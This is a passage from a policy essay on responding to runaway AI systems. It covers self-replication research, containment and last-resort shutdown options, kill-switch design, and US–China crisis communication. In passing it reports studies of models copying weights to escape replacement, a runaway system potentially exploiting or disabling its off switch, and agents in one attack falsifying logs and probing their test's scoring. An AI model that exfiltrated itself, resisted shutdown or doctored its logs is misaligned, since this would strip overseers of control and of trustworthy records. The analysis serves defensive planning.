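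The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes similar limits. Persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings, and models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks for new customers. This suggests that even the early steps are harder outside a test than AISI's scores imply.

Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when Air, Volkov and colleagues showed in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that AI agents could break into test machines and set up working copies of a model there, and that some copies could repeat the process. The researchers had told the agents to do this, and the test machines were easy targets with no active defences. The Claude and GPT models in the study copied the weights of another, openly published model because they had no access to their own. The experiment therefore shows that open models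 can spread under favourable conditions, but not that a leading private model could steal its own weights from a well-guarded developer.

A system that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. The experiments used situations designed to elicit such attempts, so they provide little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

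In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in October and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". They found only two studies of it, and the results conflicted. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a responsible experiment cannot release a self-copying system onto the internet.

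The Hugging Face attack has since shown that agents can break into a real company's production servers without instructions to do so, though there is no public evidence that they copied their own weights. For now, weights seem more likely to leave a developer's control through theft or publication, but most of the evidence that agents could not get them out alone comes from weaker models. Developers' safety policies now treat autonomous replication as a lower priority than before. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

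### Copies in many countries

Air and colleagues write that once a system can spread, "every copy must be disabled". This gets harder as the number of copies grows. If authorities had a 99 per cent chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, their chance of removing all *n* copies would be 0.99ⁿ.

| Number of copies | Chance of removing all, at 99% each | Average number left, at 99% each | Chance of removing all, at 99.9% each |
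|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 5 | 61% |

To have a 90 per cent chance of removing all 500 copies, the authorities would need to keep their chance of missing each copy to about 1 in 4,700. But a state that removed only 495 might well have made every effort in the legal sense.

In practice, the chances of removing different copies would be linked. If every copy had to contact the same server for instructions, shutting down that server could disable them all. If 500 copies were spread evenly over 25 countries and one government refused to help, the 20 copies in that country would remain even if the other governments removed all of theirs.

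The surviving copies matter most if they can multiply. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives the condition for persistence as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies appear faster than old ones are removed. If authorities removed 20 copies a day while 25 new ones appeared, there would be 50 more after ten days. To reverse this, authorities could find copies faster or make new ones harder to create, for example by having cloud companies check new customers more strictly and by repairing the software flaws the system exploits.

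Stopping such a system would depend on every state and cloud provider with a copy on its territory or machines. Gruetzemacher concludes that no nation could manage such an incident without getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. Success would be hard to recognise, since a week without new intrusions could mean either that all the copies are gone or that the remaining ones are inactive.

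### "Extremely costly" and "impossible"

Gruetzemacher takes his definition of a loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report*: nobody controls the AI systems any longer, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all. This definition is much narrower than that of a runaway AI system, which only needs to have left its authorised bounds. The break-in at the Medicare portal, for instance, would not count as a loss of control.

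Where regaining control is extremely costly, he recommends a two-step response. Containment stops the damage by taking away the data centres, networks, robots, factories or electric power the system needs to operate. Neutralisation then removes the system. If a government reconnects the networks before neutralisation is complete, a hidden copy can start the incident again. The only certain ways he sees to prevent this are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment, and he doubts that governments would do either after anything short of a near-existential disaster.

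His measures depend on severity and on whether the system is working against people. In what he calls accidental cases, the trouble arises without anyone planning it, possibly because many AI systems are interacting faster than people can follow.

| Severity | System that resists human control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: no major restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, required human approval |
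| Class 1: significant restrictions | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdown orders, separation of national networks, controls on computing power |
| Class 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic damage | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

For accidental cases he favours automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like those on stock exchanges. Against a system that resists control, officials should authorise each step separately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. A government should move to a higher class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as those measures would cause.

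No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so governments should identify such scenarios beforehand and change physical systems to make recovery possible, even if it would still involve enormous losses. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received coded permission from equipment that people control, and power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no hacker can override. Gruetzemacher also wants reserves of food, medicine and power, because leaders will hesitate to shut down infrastructure if they expect the shutdown to kill many people.

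The distinction is useful for planning but less so in the first hours of an incident, because officials may not know which kind they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear. His higher classes also conflict with a duty to contain the system without causing damage, because shutting down a power grid would cause extensive damage.

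### Three measures of last resort

If copies of a dangerous system were running all over the world, a government might look for a way to attack them all at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (RAND, 2025), Vermeer examines three measures, chosen because they could have global reach and the United States could conceivably carry them out alone at short notice. He assumes a system so dangerous that a government would accept severe damage to stop it.

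**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic parts. But each explosion would produce a field of more than 75 per cent of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take:

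15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The detonations would have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Even then, nobody can predict how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might disable the power grid instead, which would also cripple the people fighting the system. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. A government that tried to meet a duty modelled on the 1971 agreement by setting off these detonations could start the war the agreement was meant to prevent.

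**Internet shutdown.** Vermeer considers three ways of cutting the connections that copies of an AI system use to spread and coordinate. One is for all the companies that run the internet's main networks to stop announcing which addresses they can reach, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to do it.

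It might have more success with the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also use numerical addresses without any lookup.

Physical disconnection would be more robust. Disabling key groups of undersea cables and the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect to one another, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some of it.

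A shutdown by any of these methods would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants. It would only contain the system, so people would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet.

**Specialised AI.** What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the runaway system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the runaway system. This approach would do less damage than the other options, and a government could give its program whole data centres to run on, while the runaway system would have to steal computing power. But neither tool exists, and a program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to stop the runaway system. One with fewer restrictions could become a second runaway system. It would also break into computers abroad, where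 other governments could take it for an attack.

Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two, but finds none of the three reliable. Each depends on several assumptions that are unlikely to all be true. He concludes that governments should prevent such a crisis and agree on joint plans beforehand, so that they could rely on quick local and national action in an emergency. His study did not cover local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his pessimism does not extend to incidents in which people know where the system's copies are.

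*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants stressed the need to develop plans and capabilities before such a crisis. Somani and colleagues have called for more research on containment methods, which suggests that some of those capabilities do not exist yet.

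### Abuse of a shutdown mechanism

Strategic Air Command feared that an enemy might trigger the destruct charges on its missiles, and a remote shutdown for AI carries a similar risk. An enemy who stole the shutdown command could switch off an air force's defence-planning software just before attacking. Unlike a missile, an AI system might also interfere with the shutdown mechanism itself. Vermeer warns that a kill switch inside digital vermin could be a weakness for the runaway AI to exploit.

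Under Gruetzemacher's rule, circuit breakers must fail safe, meaning that the AI system should disconnect if the mechanism is compromised. A runaway system then could not keep itself running by breaking its off switch. But an enemy could take the system offline just by damaging the mechanism. That risk may be acceptable for a commercial chatbot, but it is hardly acceptable for air defence.

Frankel's answer for missiles was the disable code, which permanently switches off the destruct mechanism. This suits a missile because it flies only once, after which its owner has no use for the mechanism. An AI system may run for months, so a defence ministry that disabled its shutdown mechanism at the start of a war could not stop a malfunction in the second week, when a mistake might be most dangerous. A runaway system with access to the disable code could also use it, or trick an official into using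 it.

A one-way disable might still work for an autonomous drone on a single mission, which is similar enough to a missile. It would not help with stolen weights, because whoever holds them can run them with different software that omits the shutdown mechanism. A built-in remote shutdown is therefore dependable only where the developer still controls the machines.

For data centres, a switch that someone must operate on site is probably safer than a disable code. Gruetzemacher proposes such switches for power stations, with a restart that requires two people to prove their identity in person. An enemy would need an accomplice in each building and could not shut down every site with one stolen code. Shutdown would be slower, because staff would have to reach the switches, and an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A developer could reduce the delay by letting automatic systems disconnect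 a single group of machines while requiring people to approve anything larger.

### When "every effort" is a meaningful promise

A state with adequate legal powers could promise to stop a runaway system on the developer's own servers, rather than only to try. A treaty could require the developer's state to have every run on those servers stopped within a fixed time, because a failure would usually mean that someone had hesitated or had not prepared. The treaty would need an exception for military systems whose sudden loss could leave a country open to attack.

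Even after an agent has reached other people's machines, "every effort" means that the developer stops the model and gives each victim the information needed to clean up. The victims could judge afterwards whether the information was complete and arrived in time.

If the developer does not control the weights, a promise to render the system harmless is much more useful when the state hosting the machines has made it too. The developer's state would have to ask for help quickly, even from a rival. Moscow was reluctant to accept a rival's help after the K-219 accident.

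No state can promise to stop a system with copies in many countries, and a promise to make "every effort" could mislead a rival into waiting for a result that will not come. Governments could instead accept a narrower duty to remove the copies on their own territory within a fixed time and tell each other how many they found. This duty could also apply to systems built on published weights if it covered only the running copies that had gone wrong, not every downloaded copy of the weights.

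## Whether a state would warn its rival and be believed

Even without the 1971 duty to notify, the owner of a stray missile would probably have wanted to warn its rival, because silence was far more dangerous than admitting an embarrassing accident. An intercontinental missile arrives within about half an hour, and the rival's satellites or radar would probably detect it well before then. Without a warning, the rival would have minutes to decide whether to fire back at the owner's territory.

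An AI incident may put much less pressure on the government that knows about it. In simplified form, a government gains by warning its rival when

p × b × L + H > C

*p* is the chance that, without a warning, the rival would discover the incident and take it for a deliberate attack. *b* is the chance that the rival would believe a warning and hold back. *L* is the damage the rival's response would do, *H* is the value of any help the rival could give, and *C* is the harm to the government from admitting the incident. For a missile, *p* is high and *L* could be the loss of the country, so almost no embarrassment could justify silence. For the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, *p* was close to zero because the victim had noticed nothing and had little reason to suspect an American attack.

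A state that expects not to be believed has less reason to warn its rival. Suppose *L* is 100 times *C* and the rival can give no help. If the state has an even chance of being believed, a warning is worth sending if *p* exceeds 2 per cent. If that chance is one in ten, *p* must exceed 10 per cent.

A state's incentive to warn its rival comes closest to the nuclear case when an AI agent reaches a system that the state needs to defend itself. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for such cases in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Automated defences could make this worse. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises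 alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a defensive system that responds to suspicious activity on its own, and a rival that mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. In either case, the state that owned the system would want its rival to know at once that nobody had ordered what the system did.

Most intrusions are harder to detect, so officials can put off a warning to see whether the victim notices. But the longer they wait, the more an admission looks like an excuse.

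### One incident seen from two capitals

In the invented case of the escaped agent, an American developer's model copies its weights to rented servers in Singapore and breaks into a Chinese electricity company. Suppose the model has also put a copy on a server in Guangzhou, and the electricity company has found an intruder but does not know whose it is. Washington must decide whether to warn Beijing, and Beijing whether to ask Washington about the intruder.

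| Consideration | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing a capability | Beijing would learn that an unreleased American model can break into a power company | Washington would learn how quickly Chinese defenders notice an intruder |
| Revealing a secret programme | A serious problem if the agent came from a defence project | A serious problem if the company's network also serves a military site |
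| Exposing a weakness | The developer could not keep its own model inside a test | American hackers could look for the same flaw in other Chinese power companies |
| Legal liability | A dated notice would prove what Washington knew and when | Little risk, since China is the injured party |
| Helping a competitor | Details of the escape might show Chinese developers how the model works | Records of the intrusion would help the American developer to improve its model |
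| Avoiding a mistaken response | Beijing might otherwise blame the U.S. government and retaliate | Beijing might otherwise retaliate for an accident and start a real conflict |
| Needing help | Only China can shut down the server in Guangzhou | The developer knows best how the agent behaves and where it has been |

If the agent escaped from an ordinary commercial test, Washington probably has more to gain by warning Beijing than by staying silent. Washington cannot switch off the copy in Guangzhou, and Beijing will probably trace the intrusion eventually. Most of the drawbacks of a warning also depend on how much detail Washington gives, so a short notice would avoid many of them.

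The incidents that a government most wants to hide are often the ones that a rival is most likely to misread. If the agent came from a secret military project, even a short notice might reveal that the project exists. Beijing would also find it harder to believe that a weapon built to attack power companies had attacked one by accident.

If a Chinese developer's agent had broken into an American power company, Beijing would have another reason to stay silent. Reuters reported that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in an interview on 20 November, said people were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks and defended new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably fear that Washington would treat an honest warning as evidence for Bessent's claim and as grounds for tighter restrictions.

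### The record of US–China crisis lines

The United States and China set up a leaders' hotline in 1998, a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and a line for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) finds that Beijing has rarely used such links in a crisis.

| Year | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
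| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | President Bush cannot reach Jiang; the foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges American radio messages and then ignores them; neither side appears to use the defence line |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the U.S. election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence line |
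| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The Chinese defence minister refuses the defence secretary's call |

After a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Bush tried 12 times to get through to Beijing, the scholar Michael Green told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon called within hours to explain the shooting and ease tensions, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. China refused the call, and its defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a talk.

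The lines have worked better in calmer moments. RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, mentions holiday greetings to Beijing and a 1998 call in which Clinton asked Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

The 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade is the closest precedent for an AI accident, because the United States had harmed China unintentionally and wanted to explain. Jiang Zemin's initial refusal to take President Clinton's call is discouraging, but he was responding to deaths that the Chinese public knew about. A Chinese leader would face less domestic pressure to show anger if an AI quietly broke into a power company's network.

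Beijing took Milley's call in 2020, when it expected an attack. Ruhl recounts that Milley reportedly promised his counterpart he would call before any US attack. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial meetings, in which Chinese participants had voiced worries that others then passed on to the Pentagon. When Beijing did not take the call in 2023, the balloon had already come down and China had little to fear from missing it. One success is thin evidence, but it suggests that Beijing answers when it urgently needs to know what Washington intends, as it might after finding an unexplained intruder in the power grid.

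Beijing is reluctant for several other reasons. Chinese leaders think that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also treat a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage. Lower-ranking officials who spoke to a foreign government on their own initiative could face charges of foreign influence, so they wait for the top leadership to agree on a response, which can take days. That wait would also slow a warning from Beijing to Washington. Washington initiated all the attempted contacts in the table, so they are little evidence of whether Beijing would volunteer news of a Chinese accident.

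Beijing's reluctance over military hotlines seems to depend on the partner and the dispute. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* notes that Beijing has repeatedly avoided using its line with the Philippines but has agreed to set one up between its southern military command and Vietnam's navy.

The defence line would be too slow even if the recipient were willing, because a call requires 48 hours' notice. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so officials who requested a call when it began would have spoken on its last day.

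A written channel would avoid some of these problems. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's idea of a text line on which a duty officer can confirm receipt of a message without formally replying. Beijing could then read a warning and act on it while its leaders were still deciding how to reply. The sender would know the message had arrived, but not whether anyone believed it.

### RAND's rogue-agent exercises

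RAND's exercises on rogue AI agents show how much a prompt, credible warning could matter. Smith and colleagues ran the same two-hour scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the U.S. president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

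In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

Players in all four runs spent much of this turn on whether China had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
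- If terrorists were responsible, they might need a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

The United States could hardly ask China for help against a runaway system while mobilising against it around Taiwan. Measures such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered made sense whoever was responsible. But players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. In a real crisis, a government that knew its own developer had lost control of the agents could end that uncertainty by saying so.

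The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. In every run, players now called cooperation with China vital and said that a back channel set up beforehand would help. They also worried that China or another state might exploit the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them. If the Chinese government saw American forces preparing to deter it, it might doubt that Washington really believed the attack was an accident.

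Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hotline over ordinary networks might fail in such a crisis, and a government that received a message might doubt that its rival had sent it. The hotline would need separate equipment and a way to prove who sent each message.

All the players represented the American government, so the exercises don't show how Beijing would respond. The players also learned in the second turn, as an established fact, that rogue agents were responsible, so they never had to decide whether to believe a Chinese official who said so on the first day.

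### Showing that it was an accident

The recipient of a warning has to decide whether the incident was an accident and whether it is over. If the rival sees a missile's warhead destroyed, as Frankel wanted, it may have little need to settle whether the launch was an accident, because that warhead can no longer do any harm. But an AI agent that seems to have stopped may have copied secret plans or left itself a way back in, so its victim still needs to know whether somebody sent it.

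According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November 2026 that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The table compares the evidence each government could offer.

| Evidence | Was it an accident? | Is it over? | Main weakness |
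|---|---|---|---|
| Visible destruction of a missile | Shows little about who ordered the launch | Shows that this weapon is gone | The owner could stage an explosion |
| The developer's logs | Can show what instructions the agent had | Can show when the developer's own runs stopped | The developer, its government or the agent could alter them |
| A cloud provider's statement | Can show who rented the machines and when | Can show that they are off or wiped | Covers only that provider's machines |
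| Outside investigators | Can compare the logs with staff interviews and test records | Can check whether a shutdown was complete on the machines they can inspect | Slow, and a rival may not trust them |
| The victim's own records | Can show what the intruder did, but not who ordered it | Can show that visible intrusions have stopped | The intruder may be hiding or waiting |

Logs are the most direct evidence of intent. If the developer can show that it told the agent to look for flaws on a test network, and that the agent then found a way out, the claim of an accident becomes much more plausible. But an intelligence service could write convincing false logs, and VOA noted that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to falsify logs.

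A developer could protect its logs with a hash, a short number calculated from a file. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the number almost certainly changes too. Every hour, the developer would send the hash of that hour's logs to an outside body. After an incident, it would give the relevant logs to the rival, which would calculate their hash and compare it with the one the outside body held. A match would show that nobody had altered the logs since the developer sent the hash, but not that the logs were true when written or that no second set existed.

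A statement from a cloud provider is more credible if the provider has no obvious reason to protect the sender. Beijing would probably trust a company in Singapore more than an American one that sells services to the Pentagon. But even an honest provider can identify only the customer that rented the machines, and an intelligence service can rent servers through a front company.

Outside investigators can study the agent's behaviour as a whole. After the Hugging Face attack, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, which would be hard to explain if a government had ordered the attack. But METR published its findings 44 days after the attack ended, too late to prevent retaliation. METR is also American, so Beijing might want Chinese or third-country experts on the team. The developer would then have to show those experts records that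 it considers trade secrets.

This evidence can't rule out a secret order. A sender can be more convincing if it does something that would hurt a real attacker. If Washington tells Beijing which software flaws the agent used and which accounts it created, the electricity company can fix the flaws and close the accounts. An American intelligence service that had planned the break-in would then lose its access. It might still sacrifice one way in to protect another, so the disclosure is strong evidence rather than proof.

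An early warning is also more credible than a late one. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the intrusion is accidental, or odds of 1 to 4. It also thinks that a government would report an accident before anyone noticed it 60 per cent of the time, but would falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident that early only 10 per cent of the time. An early notice is then six times as likely after an accident as after an attack, which raises the odds of an accident to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent.

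Now suppose that Beijing has already found the intruder and accused Washington. Beijing expects an innocent government to call it an accident 90 per cent of the time, and a guilty one to do so 70 per cent of the time. The same statement now raises Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 20 per cent to only about 24 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a true explanation may lose most of its power to persuade if a government waits until its rival catches it.

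### Showing that it is over

The victim can partly check whether an intrusion has stopped. Washington could announce the minute at which the developer would shut down every run on its own servers, and engineers at the Chinese electricity company could watch whether the intruder's traffic stopped then. If it did, they would know that the developer had stopped at least the visible intrusion.

This demonstration would weaken the case that the intrusion was an accident. An attacker can also stop an attack on schedule, and a government that can switch an intruder off at will may look as if it had controlled it all along. Washington would do better to explain beforehand how the developer had found the runs and would stop them, and to hand over the records afterwards.

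A state that claims to have stopped every copy risks losing its rival's trust if another one appears, since nobody can rule out copies outside the developer's control. It would be safer to report that the developer has stopped all its own runs, that the provider has wiped the servers in Singapore, and that the copy in Guangzhou is still running. After the K-219 accident, Moscow sent a notice that was more reassuring than its own experts' advice. A rival that discovered such a discrepancy would have good reason to doubt the next notice.

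The victim's own experts could also make their findings public, which would be more persuasive in Beijing than anything from Washington. But Beijing would have to be willing to say that its rival had told the truth.

### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the United States and China can go much further than they did at their September 2026 summit. He told a panel that the United States leads in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA reported that he still thought a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

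The results so far fit his doubt. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) called the outcomes of the earlier official talks modest and considered the 2024 agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons the most significant advance. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 was warm but brought no major breakthrough, and that further disputes over chips seemed likely before the trade truce expires in January.

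Elmgren and Koh are more hopeful. They think a shared fear would protect the channel from other disputes, and they see signs of that fear in Xi's repeated calls for systems of risk warning and emergency response, and in his recent concern about "technological loss of control". Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control, which Rediff quotes from the state news agency Xinhua, is another sign of it.

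The Cold War gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, and Freeman and McFarland cite the argument that both sides had a reason to reduce the risk because of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack." The Chinese scholar Hu Bo argues that the United States and China lack the military balance that Washington and Moscow had, which makes it harder for Beijing to be as open. Another Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang, says Beijing values secrecy and the ability to retaliate more than reassurance.

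The United States and China kept a channel open in worse conditions. In the 1950s President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons as many as eight times, by some counts, but his administration also began regular talks with Beijing, which continued quietly until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. The meetings may often have been little more than organised shouting matches, but historians credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points. They show that hostile governments can keep talking, but because they were scheduled in advance, they don't show that either government would answer an emergency call.

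McGuire is probably right about any arrangement that requires the two countries to share much about their most advanced models. But governments need much less trust to exchange a short warning about a danger that frightens both of them. A channel is most likely to work if copies of a system are spreading in both countries, because each government then needs the other to act. It is least likely to work when only the owner has noticed a break-in and can still hope to keep it secret.
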